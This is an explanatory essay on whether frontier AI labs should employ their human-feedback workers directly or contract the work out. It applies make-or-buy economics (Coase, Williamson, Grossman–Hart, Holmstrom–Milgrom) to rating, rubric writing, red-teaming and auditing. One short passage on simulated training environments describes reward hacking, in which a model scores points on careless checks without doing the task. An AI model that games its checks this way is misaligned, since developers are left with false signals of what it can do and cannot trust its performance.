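# Should Frontier AI Developers Bring Human Feedback Work In House?

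## What human feedback work is and who can be hired to do it

Human feedback work is paid human judgment used to train or test an AI model. People rank a model's answers, write better ones, write the criteria for grading them, and try to provoke the model into doing harm. The main buyers are frontier developers ("labs"), the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Labs buy most of this work from outside firms, but they could employ the workers directly. Economists call this a "make or buy" decision. It is difficult here because judgment is hard to inspect and the kind of judgment labs want keeps changing.

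### From human rankings to a trained model

A language model begins with pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. At that stage it can continue a passage plausibly, but it does not reliably do what a user asks. The standard remedy is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method that trains a model towards outputs people are predicted to prefer. OpenAI used it to turn its model GPT-3 into an assistant called InstructGPT, and although the project is old by the standards of the field, its published account is unusually open about the people involved. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, worked in this order:

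1. Contractors wrote demonstrations, meaning examples of the answer a good assistant would give. These covered about 13,000 prompts, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate them.
2. Contractors compared answers. For each of about 33,000 prompts they saw between four and nine answers and ranked them. A ranking of four answers contains 6 pairwise comparisons, and a ranking of nine contains 36, so one sitting produced a lot of data.
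3. OpenAI trained a reward model on the comparisons. A reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, r. Training adjusts the numbers until the gap between two answers' scores predicts which one a contractor would pick.
4. OpenAI trained the assistant further, using the reward model's score as the thing to maximise. This step used about 31,000 prompts and no new human labels.

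In step 3, the predicted probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A))), where r is an answer's score. Equal scores give 50%, a one-point lead for A gives 73%, and a two-point lead gives 88%. In step 4, OpenAI also subtracted a penalty from the score that grew as the assistant moved further from the version trained on demonstrations. Without some limit like this, a model trained hard to maximize an imperfect score tends to find answers that score well but are not good.

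Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, adds a step in which the lab combines verdicts, for instance by majority rule, when several people have judged the same answer. Coyne also notes that newer methods such as Direct Preference Optimization skip the reward model and train directly on the human preferences. The human part of the work stays much the same.

The sequence gives a few people a lot of influence over the model. About 40 contractors supplied the judgments used to train InstructGPT, and people preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The reward model also learned whatever was peculiar to those contractors. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that they had aligned the model to "the stated preferences of a specific group of people", mostly their labelers and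 researchers.

### Rubrics and simulated tasks

A person comparing two answers can easily prefer the one that merely sounds right. According to *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them"), a 2026 article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, people in the industry had begun to worry by about 2025 that this would stall progress. Chatbots trained on ratings had become good at sounding clever but were still too unreliable for much real work. Software was the exception, because a computer can run code and check whether it works. Nobody has an equivalent test for a financial analysis or an advertisement, so labs set out to create such tests and have paid professionals billions of dollars in total to write them.

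The usual form is a rubric, a written list of criteria, normally with points attached. For example, a lawyer might write a task that asks the model to review a lease, and a rubric that awards three points for noticing that the break clause has expired and two for citing the right statute, and deducts four for citing a made-up case. During training, the model attempts the task many times, a second model scores each attempt against the rubric, and the total becomes the reward. In RLHF, a rater only has to choose the better answer, and the reward model learns the reasons from thousands of choices. Writing the reasons down in a rubric takes longer and requires more knowledge of the subject, which is much of why the workforce has changed.

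Labs also train models in simulated task environments. An environment is a working imitation of a setting such as accounting software or an online shop. The model takes a long series of actions in it, and the result is scored by a program or against a rubric. People have to invent the task, build the setting and write the checks. If the checks are careless, the model can learn to score points without doing the task, which is called reward hacking. The training data review in Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 has one section on reward hacking and lying in such environments and another on the environments for computer use.

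### The jobs

"Human feedback" therefore covers at least six jobs, and the case for hiring directly may be strong for one and weak for another.

- Comparing answers is the classic RLHF job. OpenAI's contractors also scored overall quality from 1 to 7 and ticked boxes for faults such as invented facts or harmful advice.
- Writing demonstrations means producing the answer that the model should have given. In 2022 the contractors also wrote many of the first prompts, since few customers were yet sending GPT-3 instructions of the right kind.
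- Writing rubrics can take hours per task. 凤凰网 describes a project at Mercor, a company that finds specialists for labs, on which several hundred people each wrote a question that a user might ask, then an ideal answer, then a detailed list of what made it ideal.
- Searching for harmful behaviour, or red-teaming, means attacking the model on purpose. For its September card Anthropic had panels probe the model across the whole process of developing biological and chemical weapons and score how much help it gave.
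- Reviewing real user conversations means grading what the model said to actual customers. One Mercor worker checked chats, many apparently with people in Malaysia and Vietnam practising their English, for tone and for whether the chatbot had followed instructions.
- Auditing other raters is quality control. Coyne describes two common checks: comparing a rater's answers with "gold" answers that the lab's own designers wrote, and measuring how often raters agree with each other.

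The jobs require different skills and give workers access to different information. Someone who ranks two answers about gardening learns almost nothing about the lab. A red-teamer may be using an unreleased model, a conversation reviewer reads what members of the public typed in private, and an auditor has to know what the lab actually wants, which may be the most valuable information.

### Five ways to hire

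A lab can get any of these jobs done through five arrangements. It is more useful to distinguish them by who recruits, pays and supervises the worker, and who can end the work, than by their labels, which the trade press uses loosely.

| Arrangement | Who recruits | Who pays the worker | Who supervises | Who can dismiss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open crowd platform | The platform signs up almost anyone; the lab posts tasks | The lab, through the platform, usually per task | The lab, through written instructions and by rejecting bad work | The lab can refuse further tasks; the platform can close the account |
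| Managed supplier | The supplier | The supplier | The supplier's managers, working to the lab's specification | The supplier |
| Expert marketplace | The marketplace, which matches credentials to projects | The marketplace, usually by the hour, as an independent contractor | Mostly the marketplace's project leads | The marketplace; the work also stops when the client ends the project |
| Direct contracting | The lab | The lab | The lab | The lab, on the terms of the contract |
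| Employment | The lab | The lab, as wages or salary | The lab | The lab, within employment law |

Real cases do not always fit within one row. On open platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, the buyer is a "requester" who may never communicate with the worker. *The Problems with Proxies* (2024), based on interviews with 52 requesters of AI data work, nonetheless treats requesters as arguably the most influential party.

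A managed supplier can write the instructions for feedback work as well as provide the workers. Tom's Guide's *Claude AI training leak reveals trusted and banned websites* describes a document that the supplier Surge AI reportedly created for gig workers improving Anthropic's Claude, with lists of websites to use and to avoid. If that account is right, Surge AI supplied labour and also wrote down part of the lab's standard.

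Expert marketplaces have grown more visibly than any other arrangement since 2025. Mercor, the best known, had some 30,000 contractors by August 2026, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). Its contractors are more varied than the word "expert" suggests. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports recruiters advertising that rate for attorneys, while 凤凰网 describes a former freelance journalist, under the pseudonym Katya, who first came across Mercor through an advertisement for copywriting at $45 an hour and up. She found the advertisement suspicious and closed the page. Some weeks later, still out of work, she received a message inviting her to apply, and did. She signed a contract, passed a background check and installed monitoring software on her computer. Managers called the customer only "the client", so she never learned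 whose model she was training. The project stopped two days after she started, with no indication that her work was poor, and some days later a supervisor announced that it was over.

Mercor also sends the same people, drawn from one expert network, to both frontier labs and ordinary businesses. Its chief executive presents this as an advantage in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, 2026), saying that what the company learns from serving each group improves its work for the other.

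### Expertise is a separate choice

A lab has to decide how much specialist knowledge a task needs and, separately, whose payroll the person doing it should be on. Public argument about this work often combines the two decisions by comparing an outsourced crowd with employed experts. Experts can also be outsourced, as the lawyers who work through Mercor are, and generalists can be employees. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has had generalists among its employed trainers, whom it calls AI tutors. Anthropic's weapons testing for the September card used both internal and external panels, and both domain experts and non-experts.

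Calling someone a contractor doesn't show how closely a lab works with them, either. OpenAI found its labelers for InstructGPT, about 40 people, through Upwork, a freelancing website, and Scale AI, a managed supplier. Ouyang and colleagues chose them with a screening test that measured how sensitive they were to the preferences of different demographic groups and how well they spotted harmful outputs. They then trained the labelers on the project, wrote detailed instructions for each task and answered questions in a shared chat room.

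The results give no sign that using outside labelers hurt the work on that job. The labelers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, close to the 73% agreement among researchers in an earlier project on summarising text, though the tasks differed and the comparison is loose. Another group of labelers from the same suppliers, who had not taken the screening test, agreed 77.3% of the time. The labelers were also fairly interchangeable. Reward models trained on the rankings of four-fifths of them predicted the choices of the remaining fifth with 69.6% accuracy, against 72.4% for the labelers whose rankings were used in training. These results come from everyday prompts in 2022, so they are weak evidence on whether specialists such as oncologists are also interchangeable.

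Coyne's paper separates three roles a rater might have, and who is qualified depends on the role. A rater may *extend* the designers' judgment to cases they have no time for, and then the best recruit is whoever most reliably answers as the designers would. A rater may provide *evidence*, for example on whether a diagnosis is correct, and then the lab needs someone who knows the subject. Or raters may have some *authority* of their own, as a sample of the public deciding how a system should behave, and then the lab needs a representative group and should not overrule its answers. Only the evidence role clearly calls for credentials. Raters in the extension role benefit from long familiarity with one lab's guidelines, which is a reason to keep them for years whatever their degrees. A representative sample of the public is close to impossible to assemble on a payroll.

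### What the leading developers do in 2026

Developers disclose little. EU law now requires them to publish a summary of what they trained a model on, but in August 2026 AIAL, a research group in Ireland, had assessed 39 summaries and counted 20 still missing. AIAL also complains in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* that it found some of the published summaries only by chance.

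In the September card, Anthropic states that it "partners with data work platforms" whose workers do preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, found no meaningful change in the training section of the card for the November successors. For another model, Claude Opus 5, Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) lists preference data for reinforcement learning, private datasets from third parties and chats from users who allow it, and adds that the company may use data from its employees' use of internal models. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* quotes the older Claude 4 card, which lists "data-labeling services and paid contractors" among the company's sources, along with data Anthropic generated itself. Anthropic therefore both buys data and produces its own, but neither the September card's passage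 on crowd workers nor the EU public summary gives a headcount, a supplier's name or the share of the work that employees do.

For the other developers, the evidence comes from the press. OpenAI and Anthropic have both been Mercor customers at some point, according to 凤凰网. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes the workforce that Google's Gemini and ChatGPT depend on as including professionals facing layoffs, underemployed writers, recent graduates with advanced degrees and people fitting side gigs around a full-time job. Meta bought a large stake in Scale AI, one of the suppliers, in 2025. The six largest Chinese labs spend about $500 million a year with American data-labeling firms, according to a Forbes estimate repeated in EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training*. Some of those firms also supply the labs with training environments.

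xAI is the exception. Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Pauses Hiring for Specialists to Train Grok Chatbot* (2026) contrasts it with rivals that typically rely on armies of contractors from third-party firms. From the start of the year the company had been recruiting accountants, scientists and even comedians to teach its chatbot, and by early June it had paused.

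## Judging how dependent the lab and its supplier become on each other

xAI put its trainers on the payroll while its rivals mostly bought similar work from outside. Economists' main explanation for such differences turns on dependence. If a lab could replace its supplier tomorrow at no loss, and the supplier could sell the same hours to another customer, it matters little who employs the workers. If a break would hurt one of them badly, the other can use that to demand better terms, and ownership becomes a way of protecting against it.

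Transaction-cost theory covers the expense of running a relationship that neither side can easily leave, while property-rights theory covers what people will invest in such a relationship when they expect to bargain later.

### Why firms employ people at all

In *The Nature of the Firm*, Coase (1937) argued that firms exist, even though markets can coordinate production through prices, because using a market has costs. A buyer has to find out the going price and negotiate a separate contract for each transaction. An employer replaces these contracts with one, in which the worker agrees to follow directions within limits and the employer settles the details later. Coase thought this mattered more for labour than for goods, because a buyer of goods can state the main items in advance, while a buyer of services often doesn't yet know which of several things it will want, and the seller may not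 much care which it chooses.

That fits a lab fairly well. In January it cannot specify what it will want people to grade in June, because that depends on what the next model gets wrong. But a contractor who sells hours through an expert marketplace has also agreed to take directions within limits. Coase's argument therefore supports paying for people's time instead of paying a fixed price for each finished rubric, but on its own it is a weak reason to prefer employees to contractors.

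### How a choice of suppliers becomes dependence on one

A stronger reason is that some investments lose most of their value outside one relationship. Klein, Crawford and Alchian (1978), in *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process*, illustrate the problem with a printing press. Its owner leases it to a publisher for $5,500 a day and just breaks even, because the press costs $1,500 a day to run and its purchase price, spread over its life, adds $4,000 a day. A second publisher nearby would pay at most $3,500. Once the press is in place, the first publisher can claim that business is bad and push the rent down to almost $3,500. The owner's best option is to accept, which lets the publisher take nearly $2,000 a day.

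This is called hold-up, which means using the other side's sunk, relationship-specific investment to demand better terms. The press owner can do it too, because a newspaper that must print tonight cannot easily find another press. The owner can claim a breakdown and ask for more. Klein and colleagues suggest this is one reason newspapers generally own their presses and book publishers, who can wait to print and can use a press anywhere in the country, generally do not.

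Williamson (1979), in *Transaction-Cost Economics*, describes transactions by three features. Specificity is how much the parties have made investments with little use elsewhere. The greater the uncertainty, the more often events will force them to revise the deal. Frequency matters because a special arrangement, such as an in-house department, has set-up costs that only repeated use can recover.

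Specificity can develop after the contract begins, which makes it easy to miss. Many firms may bid at the start, but once the winner has trained its people and the two sides have developed a shorthand, a newcomer can no longer match the incumbent's cost. Williamson borrows an example from the philosopher Michael Polanyi, who watched a factory in Hungary fail for a whole year to make one flawless light bulb on an imported machine. An identical machine was running successfully in Germany, but the Hungarian factory had bought the equipment without acquiring the know-how to use it.

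Williamson compares how the costs of buying and making change as work becomes more specific to one customer. For standard work, buying is cheaper because a supplier with many customers can fill one customer's slack week with another's rush, and the buyer avoids running another department. Buying gets more expensive as the work becomes more specific, because the supplier can pool less of it and every unforeseen change means a negotiation between two parties who can't easily replace each other. In-house costs start higher but rise more slowly, because a manager can change the instructions without reopening a contract, so making is eventually cheaper. Around the point where the two costs are equal, Williamson expects long-term contracts with agreed ways of adjusting the terms.

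Klein and colleagues assume that as specificity rises, contracting costs generally rise by more than integration costs. They call this assumption crucial, and the crossing point where integration becomes cheaper than contracting depends on it. They argue that it is reasonable because how hard a printing press is to manage has no obvious connection with how many other publishers want it. The assumption is less obviously reasonable for people, whose specialised knowledge can make them harder to manage as well as harder to replace. In *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism* (1985), Williamson attributed most of the variety in contracts to underlying differences between transactions.

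Williamson argues that uncertainty strengthens the case for doing work in house only when the work already requires substantial investments that would lose value outside the relationship. Labs' needs change every few months, which is a reason to stay free to switch suppliers when any competent firm could do the work. He also observes that partners who depend on each other accept changes in quantity more easily than changes in price, because a price change that benefits one is a loss to the other. A lab should therefore have little trouble getting twice as many rubrics in a given month, but it should expect resistance if it wants each rubric to meet a harder standard for the same fee, since that is in effect a price cut.

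### What ownership changes

In *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, Grossman and Hart (1986) pointed out that this account doesn't explain why buying a supplier would stop the opportunism, since its self-interested owner becomes an equally self-interested employee. And if integration always reduced these costs, a buyer could acquire any supplier, keep the old prices for internal transfers, pay the former owner the subsidiary's profits and never be worse off, so nothing would limit the size of firms.

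Somebody has to decide whatever a contract leaves open, and Grossman and Hart define ownership of an asset as the right to make those decisions about it. Hart's *Incomplete Contracts and Control* (2017) illustrates this with a power plant built next to a coal mine. The owners sign a long-term contract but cannot list every possible impurity in advance. Ten years later ash turns out to matter, and the mine's owner can charge heavily for switching to cleaner coal. If the plant's owner had bought the mine, he could have protected his investment by telling the mine's manager to switch. But the manager, as his employee, would need his permission to try out her ideas and would expect him to take part of the gain, so she would have less reason to come up with any.

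The same effect occurs in feedback work, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose an investment, such as mastering a lab's grading standards, adds 50 to the value the two sides create together. No contract can specify it, so the investor pays first and the two sides bargain afterwards. Each receives what it could have had alone plus half of the remaining gain, the even split that Grossman and Hart assume. If the investment is worth V outside the relationship, the investor receives V + (50 − V)/2, or (50 + V)/2.

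| Investor | Value outside the relationship | Investor receives | Invests at a cost of 28? | Invests at a cost of 35? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent supplier | 10 | 30 | Yes | No |
| Employed trainer | 0 | 25 | No | No |
| Lab that controls the trained team | 40 | 45 | Yes | Yes |

The supplier can use a little of what it learned from the lab when it serves other customers. A trainer who leaves loses access to the lab's guidelines, tools and model, so what they learned is worth nothing elsewhere. The lab keeps most of the value of that learning if one person leaves, because the rest of the team and the documents remain.

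Whether integration helps depends on whose investment matters more. Suppose the graders could make one improvement at a cost of 28, and the lab could make another at a cost of 35. Each would return 50, so both are worth making. Suppose also that a lab buying from outside could salvage only 10 from its own improvement if the supplier left. When the lab buys, only the supplier invests, for a net gain of 22. When the lab employs the graders, only the lab invests, for a net gain of 15, so buying is better. If the graders' improvement also costs 35, buying produces neither improvement, while employment still produces a net gain of 15. Integration moves the incentive to invest from the graders to the lab, and the employed graders are now the ones exposed to hold-up.

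### The workers beneath the supplier

In that example, "the supplier" means its owner. Most people who do feedback work through a marketplace do not own it, and the comparison has a different result for them.

Hart and Moore (1990), in *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm*, use the example of a luxury yacht to show why. A chef can spend 100 to learn a cuisine that is worth 240 to one rich customer and nothing to anyone else. If the skipper owns the yacht, the chef needs agreement from both the skipper and the customer and expects a third of the 240. That is only 80, so the chef does not learn the cuisine. If the customer owns the yacht, the skipper is replaceable and the chef expects half, or 120, which is enough to cover the cost of learning.

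A rater who works through a marketplace is in the chef's position. Suppose mastering a lab's standards is worth 50, but only if both the marketplace and the lab cooperate. Split three ways, that gives the rater about 17. Under direct employment the split is two ways, and the rater gets 25. If the learning costs the rater 20, it is worthwhile only under direct employment. An employed trainer may therefore have weaker incentives than a supplier's owner but stronger ones than the raters the supplier sends. This advantage over contract raters shrinks if the supplier's managers are hard to replace, because the rater still needs them after the lab takes over.

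Hart and Moore point out that ownership can also affect what people choose to learn. If the independent supplier masters one lab's standards, this adds 50, has an outside value of 10 and so brings the supplier 30. Suppose that for the same cost it could instead develop a general method that adds only 44 for this lab but is worth 30 to other customers. The supplier would choose the general method because it brings 37, although the lab and supplier together would have produced more if the supplier had mastered the lab's standards.

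Part of this problem has a fairly cheap remedy. Hart notes that the distortion disappears when the parties can put the investment itself into the contract, and a lab can certainly pay for a week of training. But it cannot easily contract for close attention during that week, or for a good idea that somebody has afterwards.

### What is specific in feedback work

How much this dependence matters depends on how much less a rater's work would be worth to another lab. Suppose a doctor's grading is worth $220 an hour to the lab she has worked with for three months, and $160 to its closest rival. The lab and its supplier could fight over the $60 difference. Most of the remaining $160 comes from her medical training, which no lab paid for and any lab can use.

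A skill can be scarce without being specific to one lab. A lawyer who charges $400 an hour is expensive, but if several labs would pay about that much, neither the lawyer nor the lab depends on the other. Klein and colleagues draw the same distinction for oil. They expect refiners to have little need to own tankers, because many companies can use a tanker even though it carries only crude. They expect common ownership where a pipeline ties particular wells to particular refineries. Medical and legal skill is like the tanker. It has a high outside value in the formula above, so experts have good reason to acquire it whoever employs them.

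The counterpart to the pipeline is knowledge of one lab's rubrics, tools and model weaknesses. The six feedback jobs differ a good deal in how much of this knowledge they require. The ratings here are inferred from what each job involves, not measured.

| Job | Useful to any lab | Useful mainly to one lab | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing everyday answers | Careful reading, general judgment | Rules for breaking ties | Low |
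| Writing demonstrations | Subject knowledge, clear writing | House style | Low |
| Reviewing conversations | Languages, familiarity with users | Product rules, review software | Low to medium |
| Writing rubrics | Subject knowledge, skill in writing checkable criteria | What the model already gets right, how the lab's grading model misreads criteria | Medium |
| Red-teaming | Common methods of attack | Known weaknesses of an unreleased model | Medium to high |
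| Auditing raters | Methods for measuring agreement | What the lab wants in borderline cases | High |

The low rating for everyday comparisons fits how interchangeable the InstructGPT labelers were. The ratings at the bottom of the table have no comparable evidence behind them and rest on the argument that an auditor has to learn unwritten preferences, which a replacement would also need time to learn.

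Some of the specific knowledge also goes out of date quickly. A list of ways to fool the current model may be of little use against its successor, so whoever holds it has leverage for only months. Knowledge of how a lab settles disputed cases probably stays useful longer, which is another reason to treat auditing differently from red-teaming.

A lab can change how much the work depends on knowledge specific to that lab. Williamson observes that firms unable to manage a dependent workforce would redesign jobs around more standard operations, giving up some efficiency so that outsiders could step in. A lab might do this by writing down its tie-breaking rules, using ordinary software and dividing long projects into short tasks. People who fear hold-up also avoid specific investments. In Hart's example, a power plant might locate halfway between several mines and pay more for transport. This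 makes current practice hard to interpret. Katya, the Mercor contractor whose project stopped after two days, had little chance to acquire knowledge specific to that lab. The job may not have needed any, or an arrangement that either side could leave at any moment may have discouraged useful learning.

### Workers can quit

A lab may not be able to control a trained team, because it cannot own a trainer the way a power company can own a coal mine. A trainer may resign and take everything she has learned with her. Klein and colleagues accept this point, writing that because the law forbids slavery, firms generally protect investments in human skill through contracts instead of ownership. Grossman and Hart give the example of a law firm with one lawyer and one client. The client could buy the firm and still be no better able to get special service from the lawyer. Hart makes much the same point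 about the coal mine. If its manager is indispensable, she can demand a huge raise after the sale, just as she could have demanded a higher price before it.

Workers can collectively demand more pay once their employer has spent money that only their work can recover. Klein and colleagues imagine a peach orchard with $400,000 of ripe fruit, on which the owner has already spent $300,000. Picking should cost $45,000. If the pickers can keep other workers out, they can demand $390,000, and after $5,000 for transport the owner is left with $5,000. A lab that has scheduled a training run around its graders' output faces the same risk, even if the graders are its employees.

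Hart and Moore's reply is about the assets people work with. They concede that integration gives a boss no "direct control over workers' human capital, in the absence of slavery". But it does let the owner of an asset exclude people from it, and someone whose skill is useful only with that asset has reason to keep the owner satisfied. When a customer "fires" a grocer by shopping elsewhere, the grocer keeps the shop, whereas an employer can dismiss one person and keep both the shop and the rest of the staff. Like the customer, a lab that buys from a supplier can often only drop the whole firm, unless its contract gives it a say over individuals.

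This reply is strongest for the most specific knowledge. A trainer who understands a lab's guidelines and the flaws of its unreleased model can do little with that understanding once the lab cuts off her access to both. The reply does not apply to her medical training, but the lab can find that in other people. The difficult case is someone whose expertise and knowledge of the lab's model are both hard to replace, such as the only virologist who knows how a particular model's safeguards fail. Employing her would not remove her bargaining power, though training a second virologist would reduce it.

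It also follows that who owns the assets raters use may matter more than whether the raters are on the lab's payroll. Grossman and Hart do not distinguish between employees and outside contractors when the firm supplies all the tools and other assets. In their study of insurance, a company's own ("captive") agents differ from independent ones in who owns the client list, and a captive agent may legally be a contractor. In feedback work, the equivalent assets are the guidelines, the grading software and the record of which raters have done good work. A lab that contracts with raters directly and owns all three has much the same control as an employer. If a supplier holds them instead, the lab has given up that control, though it could recover much of its position through a contract that assigns it the documents and records and leaves it free to approach the raters itself.

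## Judging whether good feedback can be secured by contract

A contract can give a lab the guidelines, the grading software and the work records, but it is much harder to write one that makes a rater read the second answer as carefully as the first. If a lab hires a lawyer to write rubrics, it can count how many she delivers by the deadline, but perhaps only she knows how hard she thought about what they should contain. The difficulty of securing careful work by contract is a reason to consider employment even where neither side depends much on the other.

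### Rewarding speed draws effort away from care

Suppose a lab pays $5 per comparison. Reading both answers properly takes 15 minutes and skimming them takes 5, so a careful rater earns $20 an hour and one who skims earns $60. If the lab can't tell careful work from skimming, doubling the rate only widens the gap, from $40 an hour to $80.

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, model a worker who divides limited attention among several tasks so that an extra minute would earn the same on each. If one task earns nothing because nobody can measure it, any reward for the others draws all the worker's attention away from it. When the unmeasured task is essential, the employer therefore does best to pay a fixed wage, with no bonus even for results it can measure perfectly.

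The result depends on Holmstrom and Milgrom's assumption that workers enjoy working up to some limit, and that within it they will put their attention wherever the employer asks. This is plausible for a physicist who likes the problems, but less so for someone reading her two-hundredth chatbot transcript of the day.

Even if the employer can measure quality only roughly, some reward for it is still worthwhile. For a single task, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (Holmström, 2018) gives the best commission, as a share of what the work is worth, as 1 / (1 + rσ²k). Here r is the worker's dislike of risk, σ² is the variance of the measurement error, and k is how quickly extra effort becomes more burdensome to the worker. If r and k are both 1, raising σ² from 1 to 4 lowers the best commission from 50% to 20%. When speed and care compete for the same minutes and the job needs both, the two commissions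 have to be equal. If care is hard to measure, the reward for speed therefore has to be weak too, however precisely the employer can measure speed.

People who run annotation projects hold a similar view. Tseng, Stent and Maida (2020) based *Best Practices for Managing Data Annotation Projects* on a workshop with more than 30 project managers at Bloomberg, the financial data company. They write that paying a vendor per transaction may make the work faster, while paying a flat rate with quality metrics may make it better. Their advice draws on professional experience, not a controlled comparison.

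Flat pay creates a different problem, because it gives a worker less reason to turn down other uses of her time. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that an employer should restrict outside activities more tightly when pay depends less on results. A salesperson on commission can be allowed to run errands during the day, since she loses sales when she does. In *The Firm as an Incentive System*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1994) generalised the point, arguing that strong rewards for results, workers' ownership of their assets and freedom from direct control tend to go together. For example, an independent sales agent earns high commissions and may represent several manufacturers, while an employed one gets a fixed wage and sells for one firm.

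Data on sales forces in the electronics industry fit this. According to Holmstrom and Milgrom's 1991 paper, the best predictor of whether a firm employed its salespeople was how hard it was to measure what each of them sold. Apart from confidential information, training specific to the firm did not have a significant effect, which is hard to explain by dependence alone.

An expert marketplace mixes the two systems. It usually pays by the hour, which is flat pay in this sense, but its contractors are free to work for others, so something else has to keep their attention on the task. The monitoring software that Mercor required Katya to install may serve that purpose. Such software can record that someone is at her desk, but not whether she is thinking. Holmström adds that ambition often motivates people better inside firms, because employees know whom they need to impress. Katya could not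 know this, because she never found out who the client was.

Employment doesn't help much if the employer attaches strong rewards to a poor measure. Wells Fargo, an American bank, measured its branch managers' performance daily and pushed them to sell more products to each customer. Some managers opened accounts without the customers' knowledge. According to Holmström, these accounts brought in about $2.6 million but led to $185 million in penalties and damaged the bank's reputation. A lab that paid its own trainers a bonus for each rubric would take a similar risk.

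Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest splitting jobs so that one worker gets the easily measured tasks, with strong rewards, and another gets the rest. A lab can assign checking sums and writing legal rubrics to different workers, but it cannot separate speed from care within a single comparison.

### How a supplier uses its freedom to cut costs

A supplier decides for itself how many reviewers to use and how much to train them. *The Proper Scope of Government* (Hart, Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) models decisions like these for a government choosing whether to run its own prisons. Economists have since tested the model in prisons and hospitals.

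A manager in their model can put effort into two things that no contract describes: cutting costs, which usually does some harm to quality, and improving quality. An independent contractor can cut costs without asking anyone, and keeps the whole saving while the customer bears the loss of quality. The contractor has to negotiate a higher price for an improvement, and gets half the gain. An employee needs the owner's approval for both, so he gets at most half of the net gain, and less if the owner could use his idea without him.

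In symbols, effort *e* on costs saves c(e) and lowers quality by b(e), while effort *i* on quality adds β(i).

- The two sides together do best by maximizing c(e) − b(e) + β(i) − e − i.
- The contractor maximizes c(e) + β(i)/2 − e − i.
- The employee maximizes (λ/2) × [c(e) − b(e) + β(i)] − e − i, where λ is the share of the gain that the owner cannot get without him.

The contractor cuts costs too far because he does not count the harm b(e). Economists call this quality shading, which means saving effort on parts of quality that a contract cannot specify or a buyer cannot check. The employee takes the harm into account, but receives so little of any gain that he does too little of everything.

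An example with invented figures, in thousands of dollars, shows how this could work for feedback. The replaceable employee's λ is 0.6, and the irreplaceable employee's is 1.

| Idea | Cost saving | Change in quality | Effort | Net gain | Supplier's return | Replaceable employee's return | Irreplaceable employee's return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap the second human reader for a crude automatic check | 20 | −18 | 15 | −13 | 5 | −14.4 | −14 |
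| Make the grading software faster | 20 | 0 | 8 | 12 | 12 | −2 | 2 |
| Build a library of difficult cases | 0 | +30 | 12 | 18 | 3 | −3 | 3 |

The supplier carries out all three ideas, for a gain of 17, even though the first does more harm than good. The replaceable employee carries out none, and the irreplaceable employee carries out only the two good ones, for a gain of 30. Contracting with a supplier that cuts quality is therefore better than employing people who have no reason to try anything, but worse than employing people whose ideas the lab cannot use without them.

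Hart and colleagues find that contracting is clearly better when cost cutting does little harm to quality, or when there is little room to cut costs and employees have weak incentives to improve quality. In-house work is better when the harm to quality cancels most of the saving from cost cutting, and either quality improvements matter little or employees are hard to replace. In their model, contracting always lowers costs, but quality may be higher or lower than with in-house work.

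Competition also strengthens the case for contractors. If customers can judge quality and suppliers compete at every level of quality, a supplier that cuts corners has to accept a lower price, so it bears the cost of the harm it causes. Labs have several suppliers to choose from, but if a lab can't tell a thoughtful rubric from a hasty one, its suppliers will mostly compete on price.

The model fits a supplier's management decisions better than it fits an individual rater's behavior. An employee needs approval to remove the second reader from a project but can skim without asking anyone. Hart and colleagues also assume that the customer can see the loss of quality but cannot prove it in court, whereas a lab often cannot see it.

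### When future work is worth more than cheating

A rater on a fixed fee per task can save 25 minutes by skipping a check, or by handing it to a chatbot, as some contractors have been caught doing. If her time is worth $45 an hour, she gains $18.75. If the lab finds out, she loses what the rest of the project was worth to her over her next-best option. Suppose the project pays $10 an hour more than she could earn elsewhere and has 40 hours left. She then has $400 at stake, and is better off doing the check if the chance of detection is above 18.75 / 400, or 4.7%. With six hours left, she has only $60 at stake, and the threshold rises to 31%.

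The same $10 premium gives these thresholds for people in different positions:

| Position | Future earnings at stake | Chance of detection needed |
|---|---|---|
| Contractor with 20 hours a week for another 26 weeks | $5,200 | 0.4% |
| Contractor with 40 hours left | $400 | 4.7% |
| Employee whose team closes tomorrow, with 8 hours left | $80 | 23% |
| Contractor with 6 hours left | $60 | 31% |
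| Anyone with 1 hour left | $10 | Even certain detection is not enough |

How carefully trainers work depends on how long they expect to stay and how often the lab checks their work. A contractor with six months of work ahead has far more reason to be careful than an employee whose team is about to close. Employment can lengthen the time people expect to stay, and an employee dismissed for careless work may also lose severance pay or a reference. But a lab that hires trainers in January and lets them go in June gets little of this benefit. Employment law can also slow dismissal, which weakens the threat of it.

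Auditors can miss things, so the chance of detection is lower than the chance of an audit. If auditors notice half of the skipped checks they look at, a lab needs to audit about 9% of tasks in the $400 case and 63% in the $60 case. The lab might do better to increase what a rater loses if caught. It could hold back part of the fee until after an audit, or a marketplace could carry a rater's record from one project to the next, so that the relationship continues after a project ends.

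The lab also has to keep its promises. *Relational Contracts and the Theory of the Firm* (Baker, Gibbons and Murphy, 2002) studies informal promises that no court will enforce and that hold only because both sides value the future relationship. A lab makes this kind of promise when it offers careful raters more work. Raters who have seen projects stop without warning, as Katya did, have good reason to doubt it.

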